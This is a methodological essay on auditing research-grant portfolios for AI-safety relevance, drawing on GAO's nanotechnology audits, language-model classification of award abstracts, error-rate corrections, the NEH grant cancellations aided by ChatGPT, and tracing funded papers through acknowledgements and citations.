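The closest official precedent is *Nanotechnology* (2008), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Nanotechnology uses materials engineered at the scale of billionths of a metre, and scientists were concerned that some of them might be toxic. The government reported spending $37.7 million on research into these risks in fiscal 2006, about 3% of its nanotechnology research budget. To be counted, a project had to have the primary purpose of understanding and addressing possible risks to health or the environment.

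GAO obtained the project lists of five agencies that accounted for 96% of this money. Its staff reviewed all 119 projects independently of one another, using abstracts, grant applications and other documents, and then discussed the doubtful ones with the agencies. They concluded that 22 projects worth $6.5 million, or 18% of both the projects and the money, were not primarily about risk. NSF funded 20 of them.

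Many of the failed projects used nanotechnology to reduce some other hazard. They included filters for water and gases, methods for cleaning contaminated soil, and sensors for toxic gas in workplaces. Others were parts of large, multipurpose NSF research centres. Much of the problem arose in fiscal 2005, when the government dropped its category for nanotechnology that improved the environment while many of the projects were still running. Managers at NSF and the workplace-safety institute NIOSH told GAO that they had moved these projects to the risk category because no other category fitted better. The agencies also had no guidance on splitting a project's money between categories.

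The White House science office accepted most of the findings but replied that the budget figures were "open to reasonable, different interpretations" and that agencies already had extensive guidance. It did not agree that more detailed rules would improve research coordination.

GAO repeated the exercise for fiscal 2010 with seven agencies. In *Nanotechnology* (2012), it found that 18% of projects again failed, but it worded this more cautiously, saying it was "not clear" that these projects were primarily about risk.

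| Agency | 2006: projects reported | 2006: failed | 2010: projects reported | 2010: not clearly about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 66 | 20 | 49 | 20 |
| National Institutes of Health | 18 | 0 | 58 | 3 |
| NIOSH (workplace safety) | 23 | 2 | 49 | 2 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 0 | 32 | 3 |
| Standards institute (NIST) | 2 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Food and Drug Administration | – | – | 29 | 9 |
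| Consumer Product Safety Commission | – | – | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 22 | 236 | 43 |

The 43 doubtful projects in 2010 accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million. NSF officials told GAO that they had counted projects with *some* relevance to risk, although the definition called for research directed primarily at risk. The Food and Drug Administration reported all of its regulatory research on nanotechnology as risk research because it considered this its mission. Some of that work concerned new drugs, and GAO could not tell how much of it was about their safety and how much was about whether they worked.

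GAO recommended clearer guidance in 2008, and four years later it found that the agencies had received none. The web page for GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) lists the recommendation as closed and not implemented.

In both years, 82% of the projects on the agencies' lists passed GAO's review, which is the lists' precision by GAO's judgement. The audits provide much less evidence about recall, because GAO did not systematically recode projects that agencies had placed in other categories. It did find relevant research outside the official total, such as 15 studies by the Food and Drug Administration between 2004 and 2007, and work on drug delivery at the National Institutes of Health that also produced data on toxicity. In the 2010 audit, it found a health subproject that the agency's computerised search had missed because the text contained none of the search terms. If enough work was missing,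 the official figure could have been too low even though nearly a fifth of the listed projects didn't belong.

Experts at the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, part of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, separately coded the 2006 research much more strictly. They graded each research project as highly relevant to risk, substantially relevant, of some relevance or marginal. The Project's *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* counts 62 highly relevant projects with a budget of about $13 million. Maynard, the Project's chief science adviser, told Congress that this figure came from the government's list of risk-relevant projects (Maynard, 2008).

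For the same year's research, the agencies therefore reported $37.7 million, GAO counted $30.5 million at the five agencies it checked, and the outside team counted $13 million. Most of the gap between the two expert figures probably comes from the different questions the two teams asked. GAO asked whether risk was a project's main purpose, and a project can pass that test while contributing little. The outside team asked how much the project would help people understand the risks. Auditors of AI grants face the same choice, and the outside team's question is closer to catastrophic-risk relevance.

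Coders of AI grants can also make the mistake that put water filters on a list of risk research. A system that predicts floods or detects gas leaks uses AI to protect people, without making AI itself safer. A codebook needs a category for projects like these that almost qualify. The federation's coders could place them under applications, but the nanotechnology agencies no longer had an equivalent category.

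### Running a reliable coding exercise

Before coding starts, the auditor should write the codebook and test it on perhaps 50 abstracts. The coders will disagree about some, and the auditor can use those cases to clarify the rules or add examples. Coders should then measure their agreement on fresh abstracts, since they have already discussed the answers to the first 50. If the rules change during coding, someone has to recode the earlier awards.

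Two people should independently code every award in the sample and record their labels before discussing them. GAO did this in its 2012 audit, and its two analysts then discussed their disagreements until they agreed. But GAO did not publish how often they had disagreed, so readers can't tell whether different analysts would also have arrived at the 18%.

Discussion is a reasonable way to settle disputes, but a senior or more confident coder may win too often. A third person can decide instead, after seeing the abstract and both coders' reasons but not their names. Some abstracts are too vague to settle, and an "unclear" label, like the one GAO used in 2012, is better than a forced answer. The auditor can then report the share both with the unclear awards left out and with all of them counted.

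Asking the funder about doubtful cases adds information that the abstract lacks, but it can also bias the result. GAO asked agencies about the doubtful projects they had reported, and changed some categorisations when the agencies supplied good evidence. Because GAO asked only about doubtful projects, the answers could reduce the number of failures but not increase it. An auditor can correct for this by also asking about a random sample of the projects that passed.

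Coders should not see the name of the funding programme. If they see a title that starts with "SLES", the prefix NSF required in its AI safety programme, they will know that NSF has already classed the project as safety research, and a borderline abstract will look more relevant to them. A simple script can remove the prefix, the programme name, the institution, the amount and any standard paragraph describing the programme. Some abstracts will still reveal the programme. To measure how much the programme name affects the ratings, the auditor can show it to the coders for a random half of the awards and compare the ratings of the two halves.

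GAO's analysts could not have been blind in this way, because they knew an agency had labeled every project on the list as risk research. Mixing in projects from other categories would have hidden the agencies' labels and let GAO estimate how much risk research the lists had missed.

Expert coding doesn't take long. At Scott Alexander's pace of 100 abstracts an hour, two people could each read 500 abstracts in five hours, though a codebook with seven categories would slow them down. If they disagreed on a quarter of the awards, as ETO's coders did, they would have 125 left to settle.

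## Language models as classifiers of award texts

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had 58,746 projects in fiscal 2025. Reading their abstracts at 100 an hour would take one person almost 600 hours. A language model can label them far faster, and it can apply written rules that are too subtle for a list of keywords. People still have to label some of the awards to measure how often the model is wrong.

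### Turning a codebook into a prompt

The auditor first copies the category definitions from the codebook into a prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each award. The prompt also needs rules for borderline cases and a fixed output format, such as one label from a closed list. A program then sends the model each award's title and abstract and collects the answers in a table.

Before the full run, the auditor compares the model's labels with a reference set of awards that people have labeled. It helps to split this set in two. The auditor corrects the prompt by looking at the model's mistakes on one half, then measures accuracy once on the other half. Measuring on the first half would overstate accuracy, because the auditor has fitted the prompt to those awards.

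Gao, Xiao and colleagues document this process on real grants and report its accuracy in *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026). They used GPT-4 to classify 8,642 NSF education awards as theoretical, practical, balanced or unclear. They instructed the model to judge each project by its main purpose, and not to label it theoretical just because its abstract contained a word like "framework". For each award, the model returned a label, a confidence score from 0 to 1, a one-sentence reason and a supporting phrase from the text.

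The prompt took three rounds of testing. In the first, on 240 awards, the model wrongly labelled 38 projects "balanced" because they mentioned both theory and practice, even though they didn't connect them. The researchers then required an explicit connection, and the rate of this mistake fell from 15.8% to 6.9% on another 320 awards. The third version fixed a different problem, in which the model mistook practical projects for theoretical ones because they used the language of measurement.

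After the full run, the researchers used GPT-4 with a stricter prompt to reclassify 961 unclear or low-confidence awards, and two people coded the 280 that remained unresolved. The published counts imply that all 567 low-confidence labels were originally "balanced", so the confidence scores did help identify the hardest category. But reviewers also rejected 11 of the 150 high-confidence labels they checked.

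For the final test, two experts coded 600 awards without seeing the model's labels. The model matched the agreed human label on 87% of them, with a kappa of 0.80. The table also includes specificity, calculated from the published counts.

| Category | Share of all labelled awards | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | 28% | 85% | 87% | 94% |
| Practical | 48% | 88% | 94% | 90% |
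| Balanced | 24% | 87% | 76% | 96% |

These are good results for categories that each cover roughly a quarter to a half of the awards. Most categories of interest in a safety audit are much smaller.

An auditor can ask the model for the supporting phrase first and the label last. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a reason that follows the label can only justify a choice already made, unless the model worked through the case before answering.

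### Classifiers that learn from past labels

Older classifiers learn a category from labelled examples instead of written rules. NSF has built one for its computing directorate, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Strategy*. It uses BERT, a much smaller language model that Google released in 2018, and NSF trained it on proposals from earlier years that already had budget tags. The tool gives the probability that a new proposal belongs to each budget area, and staff can set the cut-off. The entry mentions eight areas but names only seven, including Trustworthy AI.

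NSF tested the tool on a fifth of the tagged proposals, which it had held out of training, but the entry gives no accuracy figure. As of December 2025 the tool was still in "pre-deployment". Even if it works well, it will reproduce the way NSF tagged proposals in the past. GAO found that agencies had mislabeled nearly a fifth of their nanotechnology risk projects. A classifier trained on such a list would learn to repeat the mistakes, and it would look accurate when tested on held-out proposals tagged by the same people.

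In an earlier experiment, Freyman, Byrnes and Alexander (2016, *Machine-learning-based classification of research grant award records*) used software to group NSF awards with similar vocabulary, attached subject tags to them, and checked the tags against NSF's own records. Tags for scientific disciplines were reasonably accurate, but tags for socioeconomic objectives, meaning what the research was for, had relatively poor precision and recall. Freyman and colleagues attributed the weaker results to their sparse vocabulary for objectives. A chemist's abstract is full of chemical terms but may state its purpose in one sentence or not at all. Relevance to catastrophic risk also depends on purpose, so it may be similarly hard to classify.

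A prompted language model can classify awards even when the category has few distinctive terms, and it doesn't need thousands of training examples, which an auditor of a rare category seldom has. A trained classifier has the advantage of staying the same until someone retrains it.

### The NIH study

The 58,746 NIH projects come from *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), which estimates how much of the agency's research used AI. NIH does not record this in a standard field. In the first of two passes, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, classified each project from its title, abstract and index terms. The prompt limited the count to projects in which AI had a substantive role and excluded ordinary statistics and computing. The model flagged 9,363 projects, or 15.9%.

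In the second pass, the model filled in a form for each flagged project, choosing from fixed options to answer questions such as what the AI was for and what kind of data it used. This pass did not remove false positives from the first pass. The later breakdown by stage of development still adds up to 9,363.

In the paper's "human-in-the-loop" method, an investigator chose the questions, reviewed the output and refined the rules for recoding it. This reduced the share of AI projects in the "other" disease category from 41.5% to 17.7%, which makes the results more useful but isn't evidence that the new labels are correct. The paper reports no comparison with independent human labels, and therefore no precision, recall or specificity.

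The effect depends on specificity, the share of non-AI projects that the model correctly rejects. If GPT-4o-mini caught 90% of the true AI projects and had a specificity of 98%, the true share of AI projects would be 15.8%, almost exactly the published figure. With a specificity of 95% it would be 12.9%, and with 90% only 7.4%. The study's finding that AI projects receive 13.4% more money on average is also uncertain, because the AI group's average includes any wrongly flagged projects.

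*When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports accuracy on a similar task, though for published research instead of grants. A language model decided whether abstracts described AI methods, and human coders checked a sample. Precision was 83.0% and recall 96.2%, so about one in six of the abstracts the model flagged did not describe AI methods.

That recall figure may be too high for the full set of abstracts. The sample contained roughly equal numbers from each of the model's three classes: AI methods, other methods and no methods. If the model put most abstracts in the two non-AI classes, the sample underrepresents them, along with any AI research that the model missed. Weighting each class by its size in the full set would correct for this.

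*Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (2026) also sampled abstracts by the model's own labels, but reported only what such a sample measures directly. Of the abstracts the model labelled as biology, 95% were biology, and of those it labelled as something else, 89% were something else. Recall, the share of all biology abstracts that the model found, also depends on how many abstracts it labelled as biology. If it had labelled half of them that way, it would have found about 90% of the biology abstracts. If it had labelled only a tenth that way, it would have found less than half.

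### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million, after using ChatGPT to help build the case against them. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), the federal judge's ruling in the resulting lawsuit, reconstructs the process from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

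The agency's staff first rated each grant by hand, marking its connection to DEI and related themes as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox, of the cost-cutting team known as DOGE, then used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those rated "not applicable". The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, lists a spreadsheet containing 1,162 grant descriptions that went through this process (ACLS, 2026).

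Fox's prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It required a yes or no and a brief explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT received only the short description in the spreadsheet, and neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the applications.

The results included some obvious mistakes. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded cities to rewrite their building codes, summarising the project and adding "#DEI". It also flagged a project to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses, because the work would shed light on Jewish thought. It flagged a project to digitise books with movable flaps for promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that this explanation mischaracterised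 the grant.

The words "relate at all" explain much of this. Nearly any humanities project has some connection to culture or identity, so a model that followed the instruction literally would answer yes very often. McMahon suggested another cause, that ChatGPT inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted reasons to cancel and supplied them. That is possible, but nobody tested it. A simple check would have been to run the same descriptions with a defined category and a neutral question.

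Fox was also searching among grants that staff had already cleared. If the staff's ratings were even roughly right, very few of these grants were about DEI, and most of the positive answers would have been wrong even with a better prompt.

The final cancellation lists drew on staff ratings as well as ChatGPT's answers, and Fox had run keyword searches before he used ChatGPT. TribLive reports that the DOGE team's first spreadsheet flagged 1,057 grants, and that the team soon added hundreds more as DEI-related or "wasteful". McDonald asked the team to spare projects whose ChatGPT explanation showed no DEI component, but the team refused. About 1,477 grants ended up on the cancellation lists, and about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

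In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

### Why rare categories are hard

Suppose 2% of a funder's 10,000 awards are relevant to catastrophic risk, and a language model finds 80% of the relevant awards and rejects 98% of the others.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 196 | 356 |
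| Not flagged | 40 | 9,604 | 9,644 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is 160 out of 356, or 45%, so most of the flagged awards are irrelevant. An auditor who published the flagged share without correcting for false positives would report 3.6%, nearly twice the true figure.

A specificity of 98% is also higher than GPT-4 achieved on the education awards, where its best was 96%, for "balanced" projects. With the error rates for that category, a classifier looking for a category with a 2% base rate would flag 5.5% of the awards, and only 27% of its flags would be right. The same error rates gave 87% precision on the education awards because "balanced" projects made up far more than 2% of them.

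The auditor can recover the base rate with the same formula as for a keyword search. Epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. With *f* as the flagged share, a tidier way to write it is

*b* = (*f* + *s* − 1) / (*r* + *s* − 1)

In the example this is (0.0356 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0156 / 0.78, which is 2%. The numerator is the 3.56% of awards that the model flagged minus the 2% false-alarm rate. Because these two numbers are close, a slight error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the answer.

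| Specificity that the auditor assumes | Corrected base rate |
|---|---|
| 96% | −0.6% |
| 97% | 0.7% |
| 98% (the true value) | 2.0% |
| 99% | 3.2% |

A share cannot be negative, so a negative estimate suggests that the assumed specificity is too low or that sampling error has pushed the estimate below zero. Errors in the assumed recall affect the estimate less. Assuming 70% or 90% instead of 80% would give an estimate of 2.3% or 1.8%.

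Measuring specificity well enough to correct the base rate takes many labels. If people code 500 irrelevant awards and find that the model wrongly flagged 10, the 95% interval for specificity runs from 96.4% to 98.9%. Even if recall were known exactly, the corrected base rate could then be anything from zero to 3.1%. Coding about 3,000 irrelevant awards would narrow that range to roughly 1.4–2.6%.

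Those awards also have to resemble the ones in the audit. Suppose 1,000 of the 9,800 irrelevant awards are near misses, such as projects on fairness or ordinary software reliability, and the model wrongly flags 15% of these but only 0.5% of the rest. Its overall specificity is 98%. In a programme for trustworthy AI, where half the irrelevant awards might be near misses, the same model and prompt would have a specificity of only 92%. An auditor who assumed 98% there would greatly overestimate the relevant share.

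### Using human labels to correct the total

A safer approach is to draw a random sample from the portfolio itself, have people code it, and use the model's mistakes in that sample to correct its total. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference:

corrected share = flagged share + (missed awards − wrongly flagged awards) / sample size

A random sample of 1,000 awards from the example would contain about four that the model had missed and 20 that it had wrongly flagged. The corrected share is 3.6% + 0.4% − 2.0%, or 2.0%. The auditor doesn't need to assume values for the model's recall or specificity, and the formula gives the right answer on average even if the model classifies awards poorly.

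Being right on average doesn't make an estimate precise, however. The next table compares four ways to use 1,000 human labels in the example.

| Use of the labels | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the model | ±0.8 points |
| Random sample, correcting the model's total | ±0.9 points |
| Same sample, giving the model's labels the best weight | ±0.7 points |
| All 356 flagged awards, plus a random 644 of the others | ±0.5 points |

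The simple correction is slightly worse than ignoring the model. The model made 236 errors in a portfolio with only 200 relevant awards, so its errors add more noise than its correct labels remove. Newer versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to an unreliable model, and the best weight here is about 0.45.

The model is most useful for deciding which awards people should read. If people code every flagged award by hand, the only remaining uncertainty is how many relevant awards the model missed. A sample of 644 unflagged awards will contain about three of these, so the true interval is asymmetric and extends further above the estimate than the table's margin does.

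Design-based supervised learning, a related method, suits this kind of uneven sampling. It divides each error that people find by the award's known chance of being sampled. If people read one in 15 awards in a group, each error they find there counts 15 times, while an error among the fully coded awards counts once. The auditor can also use the corrected labels in further analysis, such as testing whether relevant projects receive smaller grants.

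All of these methods correct the model's total to what the human coders would have found if they had read everything. They can't correct for coders who are too strict or too lenient.

### Shared errors and new versions

If two language models made their mistakes independently, auditors could replace the human sample with a second model and trust the labels on which both agree. In the example, two models with 98% specificity would then both flag only about four of the 9,800 irrelevant awards and 128 of the 200 relevant ones, giving a precision of 97%.

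Models are often wrong for the same reasons. They learn from much of the same text, and in an audit they receive the same abstracts and instructions. An abstract that closes by promising "safe and trustworthy AI" could lead both models to flag an irrelevant grant. If such phrases caused half of the 196 false alarms and misled both models every time, 98 would pass the cross-check and precision could be no higher than 62%.

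A test at RTI International, a research institute, shows that agreement between machines can be a poor guide to agreement with people. In *Automated Abstract Tagging*, Long, Burdekin and colleagues had five small language models assign medical subject terms to about 20 abstracts, then compared the terms with those chosen by an automated NIH tool and by a person. They measured overlap as the number of shared terms divided by the number of distinct terms in both lists. The average overlap was between 0.17 and 0.21 with the NIH tool, depending on the type of abstract, and between 0.02 and 0.04 with the person. The test was tiny, and this measure gives low scores to lists of very different lengths, so the result doesn't prove that the machines were wrong. But an auditor who had only the two automated lists couldn't have told how far both were from the person's.

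Asking the same model twice is an even weaker check. Gao and colleagues sent their 961 doubtful awards back to GPT-4, which settled 681 of them without human review. The blind test of 600 awards, not the second pass, showed whether the final labels were accurate.

Changing models can also create false trends. Companies update and withdraw their models, so an auditor who repeats an audit each year may have to use a different one. If the new model has a specificity of 97% instead of 98%, the flagged share in the example rises from 3.6% to 4.5% with no change in the awards, an apparent increase of more than a quarter in one year.

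The auditor can prevent this by also running the new model on the previous year's awards and testing every version on the same reference set. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, the auditor can use the identical model for years. Even then, answers can vary between runs, so it is worth labelling a few hundred awards several times to see how many labels change. The GPT-4 accuracy figures in this section are a poor guide to newer models, which may well do better, so each new model needs its own test.

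### Topic and relevance

An abstract usually makes clear whether a project uses machine learning, but it may contain little basis for predicting whether the project's results could change the chance or severity of a catastrophe. Even in the education study, the model did best on practical projects and worst where it had to judge whether two aims were really connected.

Judging the quality of proposals also requires a forecast. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model. Its scores, averaged over ten runs with varied wording, had a mean rank correlation of 0.26 with the average reviewer score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

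Part of the reason is that the reviewers often disagreed. Individual reviewers correlated at only 0.24 with each other and 0.19 with the model. The gap was much wider for members of the funding panels, who correlated at 0.38 with each other and 0.14 with the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they received only two sections of each application. Larger models might also have done better.

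The model's scores also varied less than the reviewers'. On a six-point scale, Gemma's averaged scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3, compared with more than 0.8 for the reviewers' scores. If an auditor asked a model to rate every award's relevance to catastrophic risk from 0 to 10, the ratings might cluster in a similar way, and a small change in the cut-off would then move hundreds of awards in or out of the category. Researchers who track safety papers at AI conferences have found models poor at judging relevance to existential risk.

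A more cautious design asks the model questions that it can answer from the text, such as whether the project studies general-purpose AI systems or a specialised controller, whether the abstract names a harm and on what scale, and whether the project makes AI safer or uses AI to guard against something else. The model can quote the phrase behind each answer, and people can then judge the relevance of the awards that might qualify.

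The model's answers are only as informative as the abstracts, which applicants can now write with a language model. A project on screening DNA orders would fail the first question if its abstract never mentioned AI, so the sample that people check needs to include some of the awards the model rejected.

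## Tracking what funded projects produce

An award abstract describes what researchers intended to do when they received the grant. Plans change over a three- or four-year grant when a method fails or a new kind of AI system makes the original question look dated. Papers, code and evaluations are better evidence of what the team did. They usually show which systems the team tested and what kind of failure it measured.

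Tracking outputs is slower than reading abstracts and works only for awards old enough to have produced something. It also depends on authors crediting the right grant and on databases recording the credit correctly.

### From award number to paper

The auditor starts with the award number, which researchers normally give in a paper's acknowledgements. Joint projects can have several award numbers, and the auditor needs all of them. Some researchers add a prefix for the NSF division, such as IIS or CCF, so searching for the digits alone is safer. The auditor can search NSF's public repository of papers by award number. Databases such as Dimensions and Web of Science extract funders and grant numbers from acknowledgements, and may include papers that are missing from the repository.

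The next step is to collect the outputs and remove duplicates. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Dimensions to link about 57,000 NSF awards and 74,000 NIH awards to their publications. When a paper had both a preprint and a published version, they counted only the published one. They caution that papers capture less of NSF's output than of NIH's, because NSF projects often produce software, datasets, instruments and training. An auditor will usually have to find code and data through links in the papers or on the team's website.

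Qian and colleagues used the links to test whether grants whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-written text produced more papers. At NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of estimated AI use was associated with about 5% more papers, but not with significantly more highly cited ones. They found no significant relationship at NSF. These counts include papers on any subject, so a safety audit also has to classify each paper by subject.

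The auditor should classify the papers with the same codebook as the award abstracts, because a change in the rules could otherwise look like a change in the research. It is best to hide the award abstract from coders while they read the papers, as with programme names. Coders also need similar amounts of text, since a 20-page paper is much more likely to mention a risk than a short abstract. The auditor can therefore compare award abstracts with paper abstracts first and use the full papers to settle doubtful cases.

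The last step is to compare the two sets of labels.

| Award abstract | Papers | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Relevant | The team did roughly what it planned |
| Relevant | Not relevant | The project changed, the abstract overstated its relevance, or the relevant papers are still to come |
| Not relevant | Relevant | The project changed, or the abstract was vague |
| Either | None found | It is too early, the search missed the papers, or the project produced something else |

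The sample has to include some awards whose abstracts did not qualify, or the auditor will overlook projects whose relevance shows only in their papers.

### Missing and mistaken acknowledgements

Even when authors name their funders, databases lose some of the information. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* (2023) cites an earlier check that found Web of Science had lost all the funding information for 7.1% of sampled articles and part of it for another 5.8%. Another check found at least one funder missing from about 11% of records.

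If a database records a paper's funder as the National Science Foundation but omits the grant number, an auditor can link the paper to the agency but not to a specific award. *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023) found that about 60% of the region's papers with funding acknowledgements had a complete record of the funder's name, the grant number and the acknowledgement text. Up to about 40% may therefore have lacked a grant number.

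Missed papers matter most for awards with few outputs. If a search finds 80% of papers, it has a 20% chance of missing a project's only relevant paper. If the project produced three relevant papers, the chance of missing all of them is below 1%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, since a team that omits a grant number once may omit it every time.

Databases also list organizations as funders of research they did not fund. *Funding Covid-19 research* (2022) compared database records with the full text of papers. It checked 25 papers for which the database Scopus listed a private funder. The listing was wrong in 20, where the company was named in the conflict-of-interest statement and not as a funder. In other cases, the software had apparently mistaken an author's employer for a funder. Both mistakes could be common in records of AI papers, whose authors often work or consult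 for companies.

Most of this evidence comes from journal articles, while much AI research appears at conferences or as preprints, so the error rates for AI research could be quite different. Acknowledgement habits also vary by country. *Funding acknowledgment analysis* (2016) cites 2009 figures showing that over 70% of Chinese papers credited a grant, compared with over 50% of Spanish ones. Some of that gap may reflect differences in how much research had grants, but an auditor comparing funders in two countries can't assume that grant recipients in both acknowledge their funding equally often.

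The auditor can estimate recall, as for a keyword search, by reading a sample of the unlinked papers. *Cooperation and interdependence in global science funding* hand-checked a sample of 300 papers that had no funding information in Web of Science. For a grant audit, the lead researchers' own publication lists are a good place to sample. The auditor has to search the whole document, because some journals print acknowledgements at the beginning or in unlabelled small print, as *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) notes.

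### Time lags and shared credit

Recent awards have had little time to produce papers. Qian and colleagues downloaded their award data in November 2025, so they could see only the first one or two years of output from awards that started in 2023 and 2024. Their analysis of older awards was fairly reassuring, since early papers made up a meaningful share of the eventual total and awards with more early papers tended to have more later on.

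An auditor should compare awards at the same age, for example by counting papers from the first 24 months of each. Otherwise the newest awards will look unproductive. An auditor can also credit an award with too much, because a paper that appears two months after the award begins probably reports work the team had already done.

When a paper credits several grants, the acknowledgements seldom show how much each contributed. One grant may have paid for most of the work and another for a student's summer salary. The auditor can count the paper in full for every grant or divide it equally among them, and the choice can change the audit's result considerably.

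Suppose an award has ten papers. Two are about safety and credit only this award. The other eight are about something else, and each credits this award and three others. If every paper counts in full, 20% of the award's output is about safety. If each paper is divided equally among the awards it credits, the eight papers count as a quarter each, or two in all, and the safety share rises to 50%.

The audit is meant to check whether projects stayed on their subject. If the auditor drops papers whose subject doesn't match the award, assuming that another grant must have paid for them, every project will appear to have stayed on its subject.

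### Starting from the papers

An audit can also start with safety papers and trace who supported them. One group of researchers used a language model to classify every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, from 2019 to mid-2026. They then searched the safety papers' opening pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

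Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers with retrievable text, about 600 (26%) had a confirmed link to a name on the list. Open Philanthropy, which also helped fund NSF's safety programme, was credited in 120 papers. The next most credited philanthropic funders were the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8.

The researchers estimated that they had missed around 10% of affiliations, partly because they read only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements. If they missed linked papers at the same rate, the true share would be about 29%. The other papers had no detected link to a listed organisation, but some could easily have come from university teams with ordinary research funding.

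The share of papers linked to dedicated safety organisations fell from 5 of 9 in 2019 to 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. The researchers concluded that most of the field's growth is coming from outside these organisations. That seems likely, although any list of organisations will miss some of the newer ones.

The rule for assigning credit matters here too. Google DeepMind led 42 of the papers but had at least one author on 107. By number of papers led, it ranks behind MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, which led 48.

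This method shows who funded a set of safety papers. It cannot show what share of a funder's money went to safety, because it leaves out the funder's other papers. Open Philanthropy's 120 credits could be most of the machine learning papers it supported or a small part of them. The method can also miss a contributor when funding is joint, since a paper from NSF's safety programme might credit only NSF.

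### Sorting papers by what they cite

The auditor can also classify the collected papers by their references. Papers on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier work, so a computer can group them without relying on the words in their abstracts. The best-known use of this method on AI safety, Toner and Acharya's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), is now mostly of historical interest. It used a map of the scientific literature built by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University to look for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal.

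The researchers started with the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their safety terms and at least half the papers were about AI. That left 42 clusters, including some on spelling correction and electronic health records. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each, they kept 13. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of those and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the sampled papers seemed relevant. The remaining eight clusters contained 15,197 papers.

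| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 92% |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 84% |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 72% or 63% |

The shares in the table are averages of Toner and Acharya's cluster estimates, weighted by the number of papers in each cluster. Reward learning has two values because the main text and the appendix give different estimates for two of its clusters. Overall precision was therefore about 81–84%, and each cluster's estimate has a margin of ten percentage points.

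The low 5% threshold was the main advantage over a keyword search, because most papers in a cluster could use other vocabulary and still be included based on what they cited. In a grant audit, references can also show that a project has moved into a different field while its researchers still describe it in the same terms.

However, citations are a better guide to the earlier work a paper builds on than to its purpose. The largest reward-learning cluster was mostly about robots copying human demonstrations, and Toner and Acharya thought much of the work in this area aimed to make robots more responsive to their users. They hesitated before including it. Relevant papers can also appear in clusters about other topics. About 16% of the 548 papers in one rejected cluster on language processing were relevant, so dropping it lost nearly 90 relevant papers.

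The method worked less well for catastrophic risk. The map contained a cluster of 1,268 papers and books on AI risk and the future of AI, but the cluster was too philosophical to meet the search criteria and ended up in an appendix. Only about 41% of it was relevant to AI safety. Its most cited work was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book of predictions.

Clusters also change as new papers arrive. A major update in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya had published, reorganised the map so that their eight clusters no longer existed in the same form. They listed the closest replacements, but an auditor tracking a funder's output across such an update could mistake the reorganisation for a change in the research.

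### Three awards from NSF's safety programme

The $10.9 million first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems is old enough to compare what its projects produced with what they planned. Three of its eleven projects can illustrate the method, but they are too few to estimate how often NSF projects keep to their plans. Even if three randomly chosen projects had all kept to theirs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 44% to 100%.

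The researchers' backgrounds were an early sign of what the programme would produce. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a February 2025 meeting of these researchers and outside experts, notes that most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (software that runs physical machinery) or formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that programs behave correctly. In these fields, "safe" may mean that a small drone never hits the ceiling. NSF's call for proposals had also mentioned reverse-engineering the internal logic of learned models, but none of the agency's eleven project summaries mentions it.

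The workshop report covers attacks on AI agents and language models in some detail. Counting this as the programme's output would be a mistake, because the organisers had invited outside specialists in machine learning theory and language processing to broaden the discussion.

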